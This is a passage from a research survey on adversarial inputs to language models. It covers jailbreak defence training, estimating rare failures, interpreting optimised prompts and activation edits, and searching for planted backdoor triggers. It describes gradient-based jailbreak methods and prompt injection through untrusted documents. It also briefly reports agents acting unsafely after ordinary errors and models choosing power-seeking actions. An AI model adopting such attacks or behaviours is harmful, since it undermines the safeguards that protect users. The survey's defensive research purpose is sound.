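Training on shifted embeddings almost eliminated GCG's success but barely reduced that of diffusion-written prompts. Training only on diffusion-written prompts left the model open to other attacks. A model's resistance to unreadable strings is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to more natural prompts, and vice versa. After DAT, at least one attack succeeded on 18% of requests to Qwen 2.5 14B, compared with 75% for the best alternative Hu and colleagues tested.

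The choice of training prompts made a large difference. In a separate comparison at equal helpfulness, the model resisted 78% of diffusion-written attacks after training on the 16 most effective prompts per response, but 39% after training on the 16 least effective.

These gains may not carry over to every natural rewording. The diffusion-written prompts in the test came from the same method as those in DAT's training data, although for different harmful requests, so the model may have partly learned to recognise that method's style. The other four attacks each succeeded no more than 13% of the time against the model trained on shifted embeddings alone, so most of DAT's advantage over that model comes from the diffusion-written prompts. DAT also made the model less willing to answer harmless requests.

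Hu and colleagues prove that DAT's training objective is close to the ideal one if the diffusion model's prompts are distributed like real ones, but they don't measure how close the two distributions are. Al-Lawati and colleagues found that the diffusion-written prompts they studied were far less probable than real users' prompts, which suggests that the gap can be large. Testing DAT on past-tense and translated requests would be a more direct check.

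### Estimating rare failures in ordinary use

Reliability depends on how likely a prompt from ordinary use is to make the model fail. If the chance is one in a billion, a test of 100,000 random prompts will almost certainly find no failures, but a service that handles a billion prompts a day would average about one failure a day.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, use importance sampling to estimate such chances. This means searching where failures are common and then correcting for how rare those inputs are in ordinary use:

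P(failure) = E[F(x) · p(x) / q(x)],

where the average E is over prompts x that the search draws. F(x) is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 if it doesn't, p(x) is the prompt's probability in ordinary use, and q(x) is its probability in the search.

Suppose a model fails whenever a prompt contains a certain word, which occurs in one prompt in a million. A search that puts the word in half its prompts finds failures half the time. Each failure has a weight of 0.000001 / 0.5, or two in a million, so the weighted average is one in a million, which is the true failure rate.

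Under the formula, a single optimised string also contributes very little to the risk in ordinary use. If the string has a probability of 10^−60 in ordinary use and 10^−3 in the search, its weight is 10^−57. There are so many unreadable strings that their combined contribution could be much larger, but it is limited by how often people submit gibberish, for example by pasting in a corrupted file. If one request in 10,000 is garbled and one garbled request in a million causes a failure, a service with a billion requests a day would have about one such failure every ten days.

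Wu and Hilton tested their methods on three small language models with one to four layers. Their inputs were random sequences of tokens, such as English words or pieces of computer code. They counted a run as a failure if the model's top prediction was a particular rare token. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true failure probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000 for the tokens they chose. They then used each method to estimate these probabilities with only 65,536 runs.

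One of their importance sampling methods adapts GCG. Like GCG, it uses gradients to propose token swaps, but it accepts them by a rule that lets the researchers correct for the search's bias. Importance sampling gave the best estimates overall. Methods that extrapolated from a distribution fitted to the model's activations or output scores did less well, but still better than random sampling.

Importance sampling only works if the search finds failures. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

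*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that for the rarest outputs, such searches often find nothing and give an estimate of zero. The paper's method searches among activations instead and divides the path to a failure into stages. For example, it splits a one-in-100-million chance into eight stages, each with a one-in-ten chance. The method was generally less biased than the best earlier activation-based one, but the earlier one tended to overestimate risks, which may be preferable when missing a danger is worse than a false alarm. Both studies cover only small models and single-token outputs, so they are a long way from estimating how often a chatbot will give dangerous advice.

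In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) worked with larger models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured the probability that each test prompt would produce a certain behaviour, even if the behaviour never appeared in a response. They then fitted a straight line to the ten highest values on a logarithmic scale and extended it to estimate the highest value among many more prompts.

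For harmful requests, 86% of forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000 were within a factor of ten. The forecasts were also fairly accurate in a non-adversarial case, in which harmless instructions about a model's role might make it choose actions such as seeking power, although that test used only multiple-choice questions.

A system can be risky even if no prompt is especially dangerous. If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response, the chance of at least one is about 63%. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* estimates such small chances using a less safety-trained version of the same model, in which failures are common.

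Jones and colleagues' forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. This may be reasonable for ordinary use, but attackers change their methods. Jones and colleagues also point out that optimisation can find failures too rare to occur in practice and can miss others by searching in the wrong place.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, tries to make searches for adversarial prompts more relevant to ordinary use. According to its summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, it trained AI agents to write realistic prompts that bring out a specified behaviour in open-weight models. It also proposed a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses show that behaviour. Transluce's *WeirdChat* (2026) catalogues over 1,300 unexpected patterns of behaviour, from making up a user's name to encouraging self-harm. Realistic prompts are more worrying for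 reliability than gibberish, but hardly anyone would write some of the prompts that read naturally.

Ordinary failures may not involve strange text. Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) found that some agents responded to everyday errors, such as a missing file or an inaccessible web page, with unsafe or harmful behaviour, although nobody was attacking them. A search for odd strings would not reveal such failures.

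### Three deployments

On a public chatbot, optimised strings are probably a minor part of the threat. The provider can filter prompts, limit the number of attempts and retrain the model when a string becomes known. A user who wants a forbidden answer can instead reword the request many times in plain language, which takes no technical skill. Strings made on open models may sometimes transfer to the chatbot, but the results of Meade and colleagues suggest that attackers can't rely on this. Because the chatbot has so many ordinary users, the provider also has good reason to estimate how often natural prompts cause rare failures.

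An agent that reads untrusted documents is more exposed. The attacker only needs to get a string into a document, and the user may never see it. Filtering is also harder, because many ordinary documents contain text with high perplexity. However, the attacker may not see how the agent responds, which makes it hard to improve the string by trial and error. An open-weight model largely removes this obstacle, because the attacker can test the string on a private copy first. Requiring a person's approval before the agent sends data or spends money would limit the damage from optimised strings, plain-language attacks and accidental failures.

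A user who downloads a model has everything that gradient search requires, and no provider can filter their prompts. But that user can fine-tune the model to remove its safety training or feed it soft prompts, so they rarely need an optimised string. The greater security risk is to other people's products that run on the same model, because anyone can use a downloaded copy to develop strings against them.

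## What does a successful off-distribution input show about a model's internals?

An attacker only needs an input to work. Researchers who use the same searches to study a model also need to know what a success means. Suppose a search finds a string of odd tokens after which a model writes "The museum opens at nine." People might draw any of four conclusions:

- The output is reachable, which means that at least one input makes the model produce it.
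- The model stores the information, so its weights contain something specific to this sentence.
- The model has a tendency to write such things in response to ordinary prompts.
- The mechanism that produced the sentence is one that ordinary prompts also use.

A successful off-distribution input shows only that the model can produce the output. A search could probably find a string that makes the model write "The museum opens at ten", but that wouldn't tell us what the model has learned about the museum. The model's tendency to write that sentence depends on how often ordinary prompts lead to it, and one string that nobody would write is almost no evidence of that. It is also unclear whether the model processes optimised prompts in the same way as ordinary text. Experiments that deleted tokens from optimised prompts found similarities between the two but didn't settle the question.

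### Can every output be reached?

If a function is surjective, every possible output has an input that produces it, so reaching a particular output is no surprise. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that the standard layers of modern language models are surjective, as long as we can choose the input vectors freely.

Most such layers compute

g(x) = x + f(LN(x)),

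where x is the input vector and f is the layer's main calculation. LN is layer normalisation, which rescales x so that the result never exceeds a fixed length. Since f is continuous and receives only vectors of limited length, its output is also limited to some maximum length M. The layer therefore adds a correction of at most M to its input, however large the input is.

This makes every output reachable, which is easy to see when x is a single number instead of a vector. As x goes from far below zero to far above it, x plus a bounded correction does the same. The sum changes continuously, so it passes through every value in between.

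For vectors, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that a continuous function from a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was. To reach a target y, we need an x for which

x = y − f(LN(x)).

The right-hand side is never more than M away from y, so it maps any sufficiently large ball around zero into itself. The theorem then guarantees a point where the two sides are equal, and at that point g(x) = y. A stack of such layers is also surjective, because we can work backwards from the last layer to the first.

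The proof makes no assumption about training, so it also applies to a network with random weights. The right input can make even an untrained network produce any sentence, so getting a network to produce a sentence doesn't show that the network had stored it.

Jiang and Haghtalab tested the result on GPT-2, a model from 2019. Their targets were 20 sentences from *New York Times* articles published in 2025 and 25 sequences of random words. For each target token, they used gradient descent to find an input vector that produced it. They succeeded for all 45 targets, including a 37-word news sentence that GPT-2 can't have encountered in training. They therefore advise caution when inferring from a model's outputs that it contains private or copyrighted text, especially if the inputs are unusual.

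The theorem has important limits. It concerns freely chosen vectors, not tokens. It also concerns a single pass through the model, with one input vector for each output. When a model generates text, it has to use its own output as the next input. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that surjectivity then fails after only two steps. The whole stack of layers can move a vector by no more than some fixed distance, so if the first output becomes the next input, the second output must lie within that distance of the first. (In their proof, the model feeds back the vector itself, whereas a real model first converts it to a token, so this doesn't show that any particular sentence is out of reach.)

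The proof also gives no method for finding the input. Gradient descent was enough for GPT-2, but in the worst case the search could be intractable.

If a model always picks the most probable next token, each prompt has only one continuation, so short prompts made of tokens cannot produce most long texts. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 prompts of 20 tokens and 10^225 texts of 50 tokens, so at most one in 10^135 of these texts can be the continuation of a 20-token prompt.

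### How far can ten tokens steer a model?

A single output token is much easier to reach. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) borrowed the reachable set from control theory, the study of how to steer machines and other systems. In their experiments, the reachable set contains every token that can become a model's top prediction if we add a few tokens of our choice before a fixed text.

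They took extracts of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for up to ten tokens to put in front, using GCG for all but the shortest additions. They tried three kinds of target:

| Target token | How often the search reached it |
|---|---|
| The token that really comes next in the article | Over 97%, on all three models |
| One of the 75 tokens the model considered most likely | At least 85%, on all three models |
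| A token drawn evenly from the whole ranking, from most to least likely | 46%, on Falcon-7b |

The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because the model would presumably have predicted many of these tokens without any added tokens. The last is more surprising. Adding four or fewer tokens was enough to turn some of the tokens that Falcon-7b had ranked least likely into its top prediction. Among the tokens that the search reached, low-ranked ones did not need longer additions than high-ranked ones.

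An optimised prompt may produce an output that has a low probability on ordinary text. If four odd tokens can turn a model's least likely word into its most likely one, their success is weak evidence of what the model tends to write.

The other 54% of tokens may or may not be reachable, because a search can fail even if a suitable prompt exists. Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit in the other direction, but only for a single attention layer. An output is unreachable if

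‖perpendicular part‖ > kγ,

where the perpendicular part is the component of the layer's original output at right angles to the target, and k is the number of added tokens. The number γ depends on the fixed text, the layer's weights and the maximum length of the embeddings. Each added token can cancel only a limited amount of the original output, so the set of provably unreachable outputs shrinks as k grows.

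### Cramming a text into one vector

A single freely chosen vector can make a model reproduce several pages of text. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues trained a one-vector soft prompt until the model predicted a chosen text. With Llama-3.1-8B, this worked for texts of up to 1,568 tokens.

If an optimised input made a model reproduce text by retrieving a stored copy, it should work better for texts the model had trained on. Kuratov and colleagues compared old books, which were probably in the training data, with fan fiction published after October 2024, which was not. The model could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens of either, and still up to 792 tokens of random words.

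They also measured how much the vector reduced the number of bits needed to encode the text with the model. The average reduction was about 4,900 bits for books, 4,800 for fan fiction and 4,500 for random words, so the vector seems to supply roughly the same amount of information whatever the text. It can reproduce longer passages of ordinary prose than of random words because the model can already predict much of the prose.

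The vector has plenty of room for this information. It consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. Listing the 1,568 vocabulary tokens it reproduces takes only about 26,600 bits.

In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found a weakness in how the earlier work measured success. That work required the model to predict 99% of the tokens correctly, but gave it the correct preceding tokens each time. The remaining errors tend to fall on the first or second token, and when the model generates the text by itself, an error there usually ruins everything that follows. On texts of 1,568 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B predicted 99.96% of the tokens correctly when given the correct preceding tokens, but only 40% when generating the text by itself.

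Their own method starts with one token and adds the next only when the model reproduces the text so far perfectly. It reached an average of 1,438 tokens on the same model, so the original claim about capacity holds up fairly well under a stricter test.

### What the crammed vectors do to the model

If a crammed vector represented its text in a form the model normally uses, different searches for the same text should find similar vectors. Kuratov and colleagues found that two vectors for the same text were often no more alike than vectors for different texts. Points on the straight line between two successful vectors produced errors. Tarasov and colleagues started searches from the same vector and changed only the step size. The resulting vectors were still far apart and almost at right angles, as two random vectors would be in such a high-dimensional space.

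The solutions may be less isolated than this suggests. In *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) used two vectors to produce hundreds of tokens in a single pass through the model. They found curved paths between different solutions for the same text, which showed that the solutions formed connected regions. The task is different, but the result shows that solutions can be connected even when the straight path between them fails.

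*On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens* (Bondarenko, Palkin and Tikunov, 2026) used the same two vectors to test whether paraphrases lead to similar solutions. The solutions were somewhat similar for one vector and only weakly similar for the other. Forcing the second vector to resemble a standard representation of the sentence's meaning made the reproduction much less accurate. The vectors therefore contain traces of meaning, but they don't summarise the sentence in a form the model could use.

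The strongest evidence that the vectors don't work through an ordinary mechanism is that they disrupt the model's other abilities. Tarasov and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short passage from four options. They crammed each passage into a vector and put the vector in front of the passage, so the model still had the full text. Accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%, where guessing would give 25%.

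On MMLU, an exam-style test for which the model had to write out its answers, accuracy fell almost to zero. A random vector in the same place did little harm. The damage evidently comes from how the search changed the vector, not just from the vector being unfamiliar to the model.

To trace the damage, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the vector in some layers and not others. Blocking it in the first several layers restored accuracy on HellaSwag but destroyed the model's ability to reproduce the text. Blocking it in late layers, where the vector received the most attention, changed little. The vector therefore seems to work by taking over early calculations that the model needs for normal reading. (Blocking attention is itself an artificial change to the model's activations, which can cause problems of its own.)

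The model must still be using some of its ordinary abilities, because it can reproduce twice as much prose as random text. But perfect reproduction doesn't show that everything the model does here also happens with ordinary prompts.

### Counting bits

Some successful inputs reveal something about what a model stores. We can identify them by comparing the information in the prompt with the information in the output.

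The cost of a text in bits is

cost = −log₂ p(text),

where p(text) is the probability that the model gives the text without a prompt. At a perplexity of 20, each token costs about 4.3 bits, so a sentence of 28 tokens costs about 120 bits and a passage of 93 tokens costs about 400.

A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry up to

20 × log₂(32,000) ≈ 299 bits,

because there are about 2^299 such prompts.

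Suppose a search finds a 20-token prompt that makes the model produce the 120-bit sentence. At most 2^120 texts can have code lengths of 120 bits or less, since otherwise their probabilities would add up to more than one. There are far more 20-token prompts than that, so each of these texts could have its own prompt even if the model had stored none of them. Because the search uses the target sentence to choose the prompt, the prompt may encode the sentence in a form the model can decode. Finding such a prompt is therefore no evidence that the model stored the sentence.

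Now suppose that the same kind of prompt produces the 400-bit passage word for word. The 20-token prompts have at most 2^299 continuations between them. Each continuation that takes 400 bits or more to encode has a probability of at most 2^−400, so their combined probability is at most 2^−101. A text drawn at random from the model's own distribution would therefore have less than a one in 10^30 chance of being a 400-bit text with a working prompt. So about 100 bits or more of the passage must have come from the model rather than the prompt.

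This still doesn't prove that the model memorised the passage. Real text doesn't come from the model's distribution, and the model may underestimate its probability. For instance, a model may give a legal text in Finnish a low probability at first and adapt to it slowly. A few prompt tokens that signal the language and the type of document could make each later token slightly more probable. Over a long passage, this could reduce the number of bits needed to encode the text by more than the number of bits in the prompt, even if the model used only its general knowledge of Finnish law.

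Soft prompts are poor evidence that a model has stored a text, because a single vector has 65,536 bits, enough room for almost any text researchers are likely to test.

### A compression test for memorisation

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, turned a similar idea into a test. They define the adversarial compression ratio as

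ratio = number of tokens in the text / number of tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it.

A training text counts as memorised if the ratio of its length to that of the shortest prompt that produces it is above a threshold, set at 1. The search for the shortest prompt starts by running GCG on five random tokens. If GCG finds a working prompt, the search tries again with one token fewer, and if it fails, the search adds five. This method can miss shorter prompts, so the true ratio may be higher than the estimate.

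In tests on Pythia models, the search never found a prompt shorter than the target when the target was random tokens or a sentence from a news article published after the models' training. For Pythia-1.4B, it found shorter prompts for almost half of a set of famous quotations. It also found them for a few Wikipedia sentences, mostly formulaic ones that appear many times online. Larger models had memorised more of the quotations by this measure.

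The ratio counts tokens instead of bits, which makes the threshold of 1 too lenient in theory. A prompt token can carry about 15 bits, while the model needs only about 4.3 bits to encode a token of ordinary text. Six prompt tokens could therefore carry all the information in an ordinary 20-token sentence, so a text would have to be about three and a half times as long as its prompt before the ratio suggested that the model had stored it. Schwarzschild and colleagues leave the choice of threshold open and suggest alternatives, such as the ratio that an ordinary compression program achieves on the same text. They also acknowledge that a short instruction to count to 1,000 would get a very high ratio, although the model would be following a rule.

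In practice, a model may decode odd prompts so inefficiently that the lenient threshold causes no false positives, as the results for news sentences suggest. But Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) later found one when they repeated the test on Llama 2 13B in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. As in the original work, the test succeeded for a famous quotation from the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. It also succeeded for a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained. The model may well have memorised Gretzky's words, but passing the test doesn't show that it did.

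### Comparing with text the model can't have memorised

Cooper and colleagues propose running the same procedure on similar texts that were not in the training data. Each text gets a score for how easily the procedure makes the model produce it. If N comparison texts have been scored, the result for a suspected training text is

p = (1 + number of comparison texts that score at least as high) / (N + 1).

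If the suspected text scores higher than all 99 comparison texts, the p-value is 0.01. Researchers who claim memorisation only when p is at most 0.01 will misclassify no more than 1% of non-memorised texts, on average. This limit holds for any kind of prompt. If an optimised prompt can make a model output almost anything, the comparison texts will also score highly, and the test will not support a claim of memorisation.

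The guarantee depends on how closely the comparison texts match the training texts. If the comparison texts were harder to predict for some other reason, such as a new topic, ordinary training texts would look memorised. A text that fails the test may still be in the model's weights.

The comparison matters even without optimised prompts. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it reproduced the next ten tokens exactly. Its success rate on passages outside its training data was about 24% of its rate on passages inside it. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore just predictable text.

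They also distinguish what a model has stored from what it is likely to output. When they tested Llama 3.1 70B on books, a 50-token continuation with a probability of only 10^−27 could sometimes count as memorised, because comparable passages from a book outside the training data were even less likely. The model has stored something about such a passage, but in practice sampling would never produce it.

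Researchers can also make a success informative by keeping the answer out of the search, so that the prompt can't encode it. Schwarzschild and colleagues did this with the Llama 2 model fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. Using prompts optimised without any information about the right answers, they got 57% of the answers from the original model and 50% from the fine-tuned one. Some could be lucky guesses, but this is better evidence that the knowledge survived than a success with a prompt optimised to produce a given answer. The fine-tuned model also answered questions correctly in Russian without any optimisation.

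### Images that excite a neuron

Researchers also use feature visualisation, which means searching for inputs that strongly activate a chosen part of a network, such as one neuron. The hope is that if the result looks like a dog's snout, the neuron detects dogs' snouts. The search proves that the image activates the neuron, but the researcher wants to know what the neuron does with ordinary photographs.

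The input that activates a neuron most strongly can be very different from the inputs that activate it in normal use. For example, a neuron's activation might be 5 for photographs of snouts, close to 0 for other photographs, and 40 for a pattern of coloured speckles that no photograph contains. A search for the strongest activation would correctly return the speckles, but that result wouldn't show that the neuron's only function in normal use is to detect snouts.

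In *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used such searches to produce images that people couldn't recognise but that networks assigned to familiar classes with very high confidence. Some looked like static and others like abstract patterns. In a more recent example, Salvatore and colleagues sampled perceptual manifolds in which nearly all the images looked like noise.

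To get recognisable pictures, researchers restrict the search. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes several ways to do this. One penalises fine, high-contrast patterns. Another requires the image to activate the neuron even after small shifts, rotations and changes of scale. The strongest restriction uses an image generator, so that every candidate looks like a photograph.

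Each restriction makes it harder to learn about the network from the picture. A generator trained on photographs of animals will return something that looks like an animal, whatever the neuron detects. An unrestricted search finds adversarial noise, while a very strongly restricted one does little more than pick the best example from a collection of photographs.

Such a collection may be more useful. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict which of two photographs would activate part of a network more strongly. People were right 82% of the time after studying synthetic images, known as feature visualisations, and 92% of the time after studying photographs that strongly activated the same part. Guessing would give 50%. Feature visualisations therefore contain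 information about ordinary behaviour, but less than well-chosen natural examples do.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) make a more fundamental criticism of feature visualisation in *Don't trust your eyes*. They altered networks so that feature visualisations showed arbitrary pictures but the networks still behaved normally on natural images. This is possible because the images produced during a visualisation search look different from photographs, so a small circuit in the network can detect the difference and switch the neuron being visualised to another function.

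An ordinary network is unlikely to contain such a deliberate trick, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered one. They compared its activations for visualisations of a class with those for photographs of the same class. The activations were very different in much of the network and became similar only in later layers. Melamed, McCabe and Huang found a similar late convergence for optimised prompts.

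Geirhos and colleagues also proved that we can't use visualisations to reliably predict how a neuron responds to other inputs unless we already know that the network computes an unusually simple function. The proof rules out a guarantee of correct predictions, which is compatible with the finding that people predict better than chance.

### Dreaming in fluent text

Thompson and colleagues adapted feature visualisation, which they call dreaming, to language models. Their search extends GCG and rewards prompts for activating a chosen neuron and for having low perplexity. It varies the balance between the two, keeping a range of prompts from fairly natural ones with moderate activation to stranger ones with higher activation.

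A range of prompts, from fluent to less fluent, is more informative than the single prompt that activates a neuron most. If a neuron responds to words about sailing in ordinary text, and the prompts stay about sailing as they become less fluent, then the less fluent prompts probably exaggerate the neuron's normal function. If the theme suddenly changes at high perplexity, the search may have found the text equivalent of the speckled patterns that optimisation can produce in images. Thompson and colleagues also compare the prompts with the dataset passages that activate the same neuron most.

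Fluent prompts can reveal how a neuron responds to text that a dataset is too small to contain, such as a rare combination of words. Researchers can test an interpretation based on such prompts by checking whether it correctly predicts the neuron's activation on new natural text.

### Searching for a planted trigger

In most of these studies, nobody knows the right answer. Backdoors are an exception because researchers plant them, by training a model to behave normally unless the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a small patch in an image. They can then test whether a search recovers that trigger.

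In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition, the organisers trained language models to respond to secret trigger phrases with particular target texts. They gave participants the targets and asked them to find the triggers. One score measured how reliably the submitted strings produced the targets, and another measured how closely those strings resembled the real triggers.

The leading teams found strings that reliably produced the targets, but these were mostly not the triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best scores for resemblance to the triggers were around 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Randomly chosen sentences of a similar kind scored about the same. The strings therefore revealed almost nothing about which triggers the models had stored.

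A string that works on a suspect model is therefore weak evidence of a planted backdoor, since a search might also find a working string in a clean model. Researchers can instead look for outputs that are unusually easy to reach. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) searched, for each class, for the smallest pattern that made an image classifier assign any picture to that class. They flagged a class if its pattern was much smaller than the rest. The other classes served as the comparison, as texts outside the training data do in the test for memorisation.

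The patterns Wang and colleagues recovered often resembled the planted triggers, but in some networks they looked different and appeared in another part of the image. To test whether these patterns still exploited the same backdoor, they retrained the networks to ignore them, which also made the original triggers largely ineffective. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than resemblance, because a change aimed at one input also affected the other. A similar test could help with optimised prompts. If researchers train a model to ignore an optimised prompt and its response to a natural prompt changes in the same way, while unrelated prompts are unaffected, the two prompts probably depend on some of the same internal mechanisms.

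## Do edits to a model's activations raise the same problem?

Researchers can change a model's activations directly, instead of searching for an input, and see how the output changes. But an edited activation, like an optimised prompt, may work by giving the later layers inputs that ordinary text never produces.

Activation patching replaces all or part of an activation with its value from a run on another input. For example, researchers can run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", save one component's activation, and insert it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component seems to matter for retrieving the locations of landmarks. Steering adds a vector to an activation to push the output towards a chosen behaviour.

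Jiang and Haghtalab proved that freely chosen input vectors can produce any activation. But prompts consist of tokens, so there are only finitely many of a given length, and almost no point in activation space exactly matches an activation that one of them produces. A tiny mismatch would hardly matter, but edits may land far from natural activations and work only for that reason.

### Points on a circle

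Suppose a layer represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. Monday and Thursday are three days apart, or about 154°. The midpoint of the straight line between them is only cos(77°) ≈ 0.22 from the centre. Natural activations are all at distance 1, so this midpoint is unlike any of them, even though it is the average of two. Moving halfway along the circle instead gives a point between Tuesday and Wednesday.

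Patching can also move a point off the circle, but outward. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that swapping coordinates can lead outside almost any shape. The only convex exceptions are boxes with sides parallel to the axes.

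They also compared natural activations in language models with those produced by three common editing methods: adding the difference between two average activations, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and patching along learned directions. All three moved the activations away from natural ones, as measured by the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the points in one collection have to move on average to match another.

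### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call edited activations divergent if they fall outside the natural distribution. Divergence can be harmless if the later layers ignore it. If the next step multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and v is a vector for which Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh,

so adding v changes nothing in the result. Divergence is pernicious if it activates a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs and affects the output.

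Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that receives an activation of four numbers and computes three units:

unit 1 = σ(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = σ(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = σ(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

As before, σ replaces negative numbers with zero. The score is the sum of the units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations. To steer from B to A, we add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

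| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steered from (0, 0, 1, 0): (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Steered from (0, 0, 1, 1): (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

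Steering changes the answer to A both times. For (0, 0, 1, 0), the whole score comes from unit 3, which is zero for every natural activation, so the change in answer doesn't show that the added vector captures how the network recognises class A.

As a check, Grant and colleagues move the steered activation to the nearest point on the line between the two natural A activations. The score then falls to zero, which they take as confirmation that divergence caused the change. The check is weaker than it looks because, as on the circle, an average of natural activations is a poor standard for what is natural. The nearest point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A activations, and the network doesn't assign it to class A either. The check also cancels the effect of steering from (0, 0, 1, 1), where unit 3 stayed at zero.

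An edit can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and an extra number that represents the context. With natural activations, the network outputs C only if the context number is above 1.25. After steering from (0, 0, 1, 0), that threshold falls to 0.75. A researcher who tested the edit only at 0.5 would miss this change, and nobody can test every context.

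Whether divergence is harmful also depends on what the researcher claims. If later layers cancel out a change, it doesn't affect a claim about the model's output, but it may undermine a claim about the steps that produce that output.

### Dormant pathways and the patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching can work by combining two directions that normally have no effect. Activations vary along the first, but later layers ignore it. The second could change the output, but it is dormant because natural activations don't vary along it.

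Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x. It computes three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs the third plus twice the second. The output doesn't depend on the first hidden number, and the second is always zero, so only the third carries x to the output.

Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in part of its activation from a run on 5. If we patch only along the direction halfway between the first two hidden numbers, the activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if we had replaced x with 5, although the third number, which normally carries x to the output, is still 1.

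Patching the third number instead gives (1, 0, 5), and the output is also 5. This activation is unnatural too, because the first and third numbers are normally equal, but the mismatch is harmless because the output doesn't depend on the first number. An unnatural activation is therefore misleading only if the unnatural part causes the change in output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. In one example, a sentence mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", so the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model relies on the order of the two names, and that the feed-forward part of one middle layer contributes almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues still searched this part for a direction that would make the model favour the wrong name when patched. They used distributed alignment search, which finds directions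 by gradient descent.

For comparison, they ran the same search on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Feed-forward part | Residual stream |
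|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected component | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected component is the part that has no effect on the output of the next matrix or, for the residual stream, on the attention heads known to use the name order. Removing it barely changed the result for the residual stream but eliminated most of the effect in the feed-forward part. Patching the whole feed-forward activation even slightly increased the model's confidence in the right name.

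Such directions are easy to find because the space is large. The feed-forward part has 3,072 activations, which a matrix converts into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the result. Some of these dimensions are likely to vary with any feature the layer receives, and a search can combine them with a dormant direction.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern when they patched GPT-2 XL to change its answers to factual questions. They also showed that a well-known method for editing facts by changing a layer's weights is approximately equivalent to this kind of intervention, so a successful edit doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

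### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped develop distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They argue that these directions reflect how networks represent information, and that natural activations often vary in ways that later layers ignore, so a good explanation can include a disconnected component.

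Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. The feed-forward patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything relevant. The log-odds measure can make a small effect look large. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model's preference for it roughly halves, but its answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so three effects of this size would be enough to change it.

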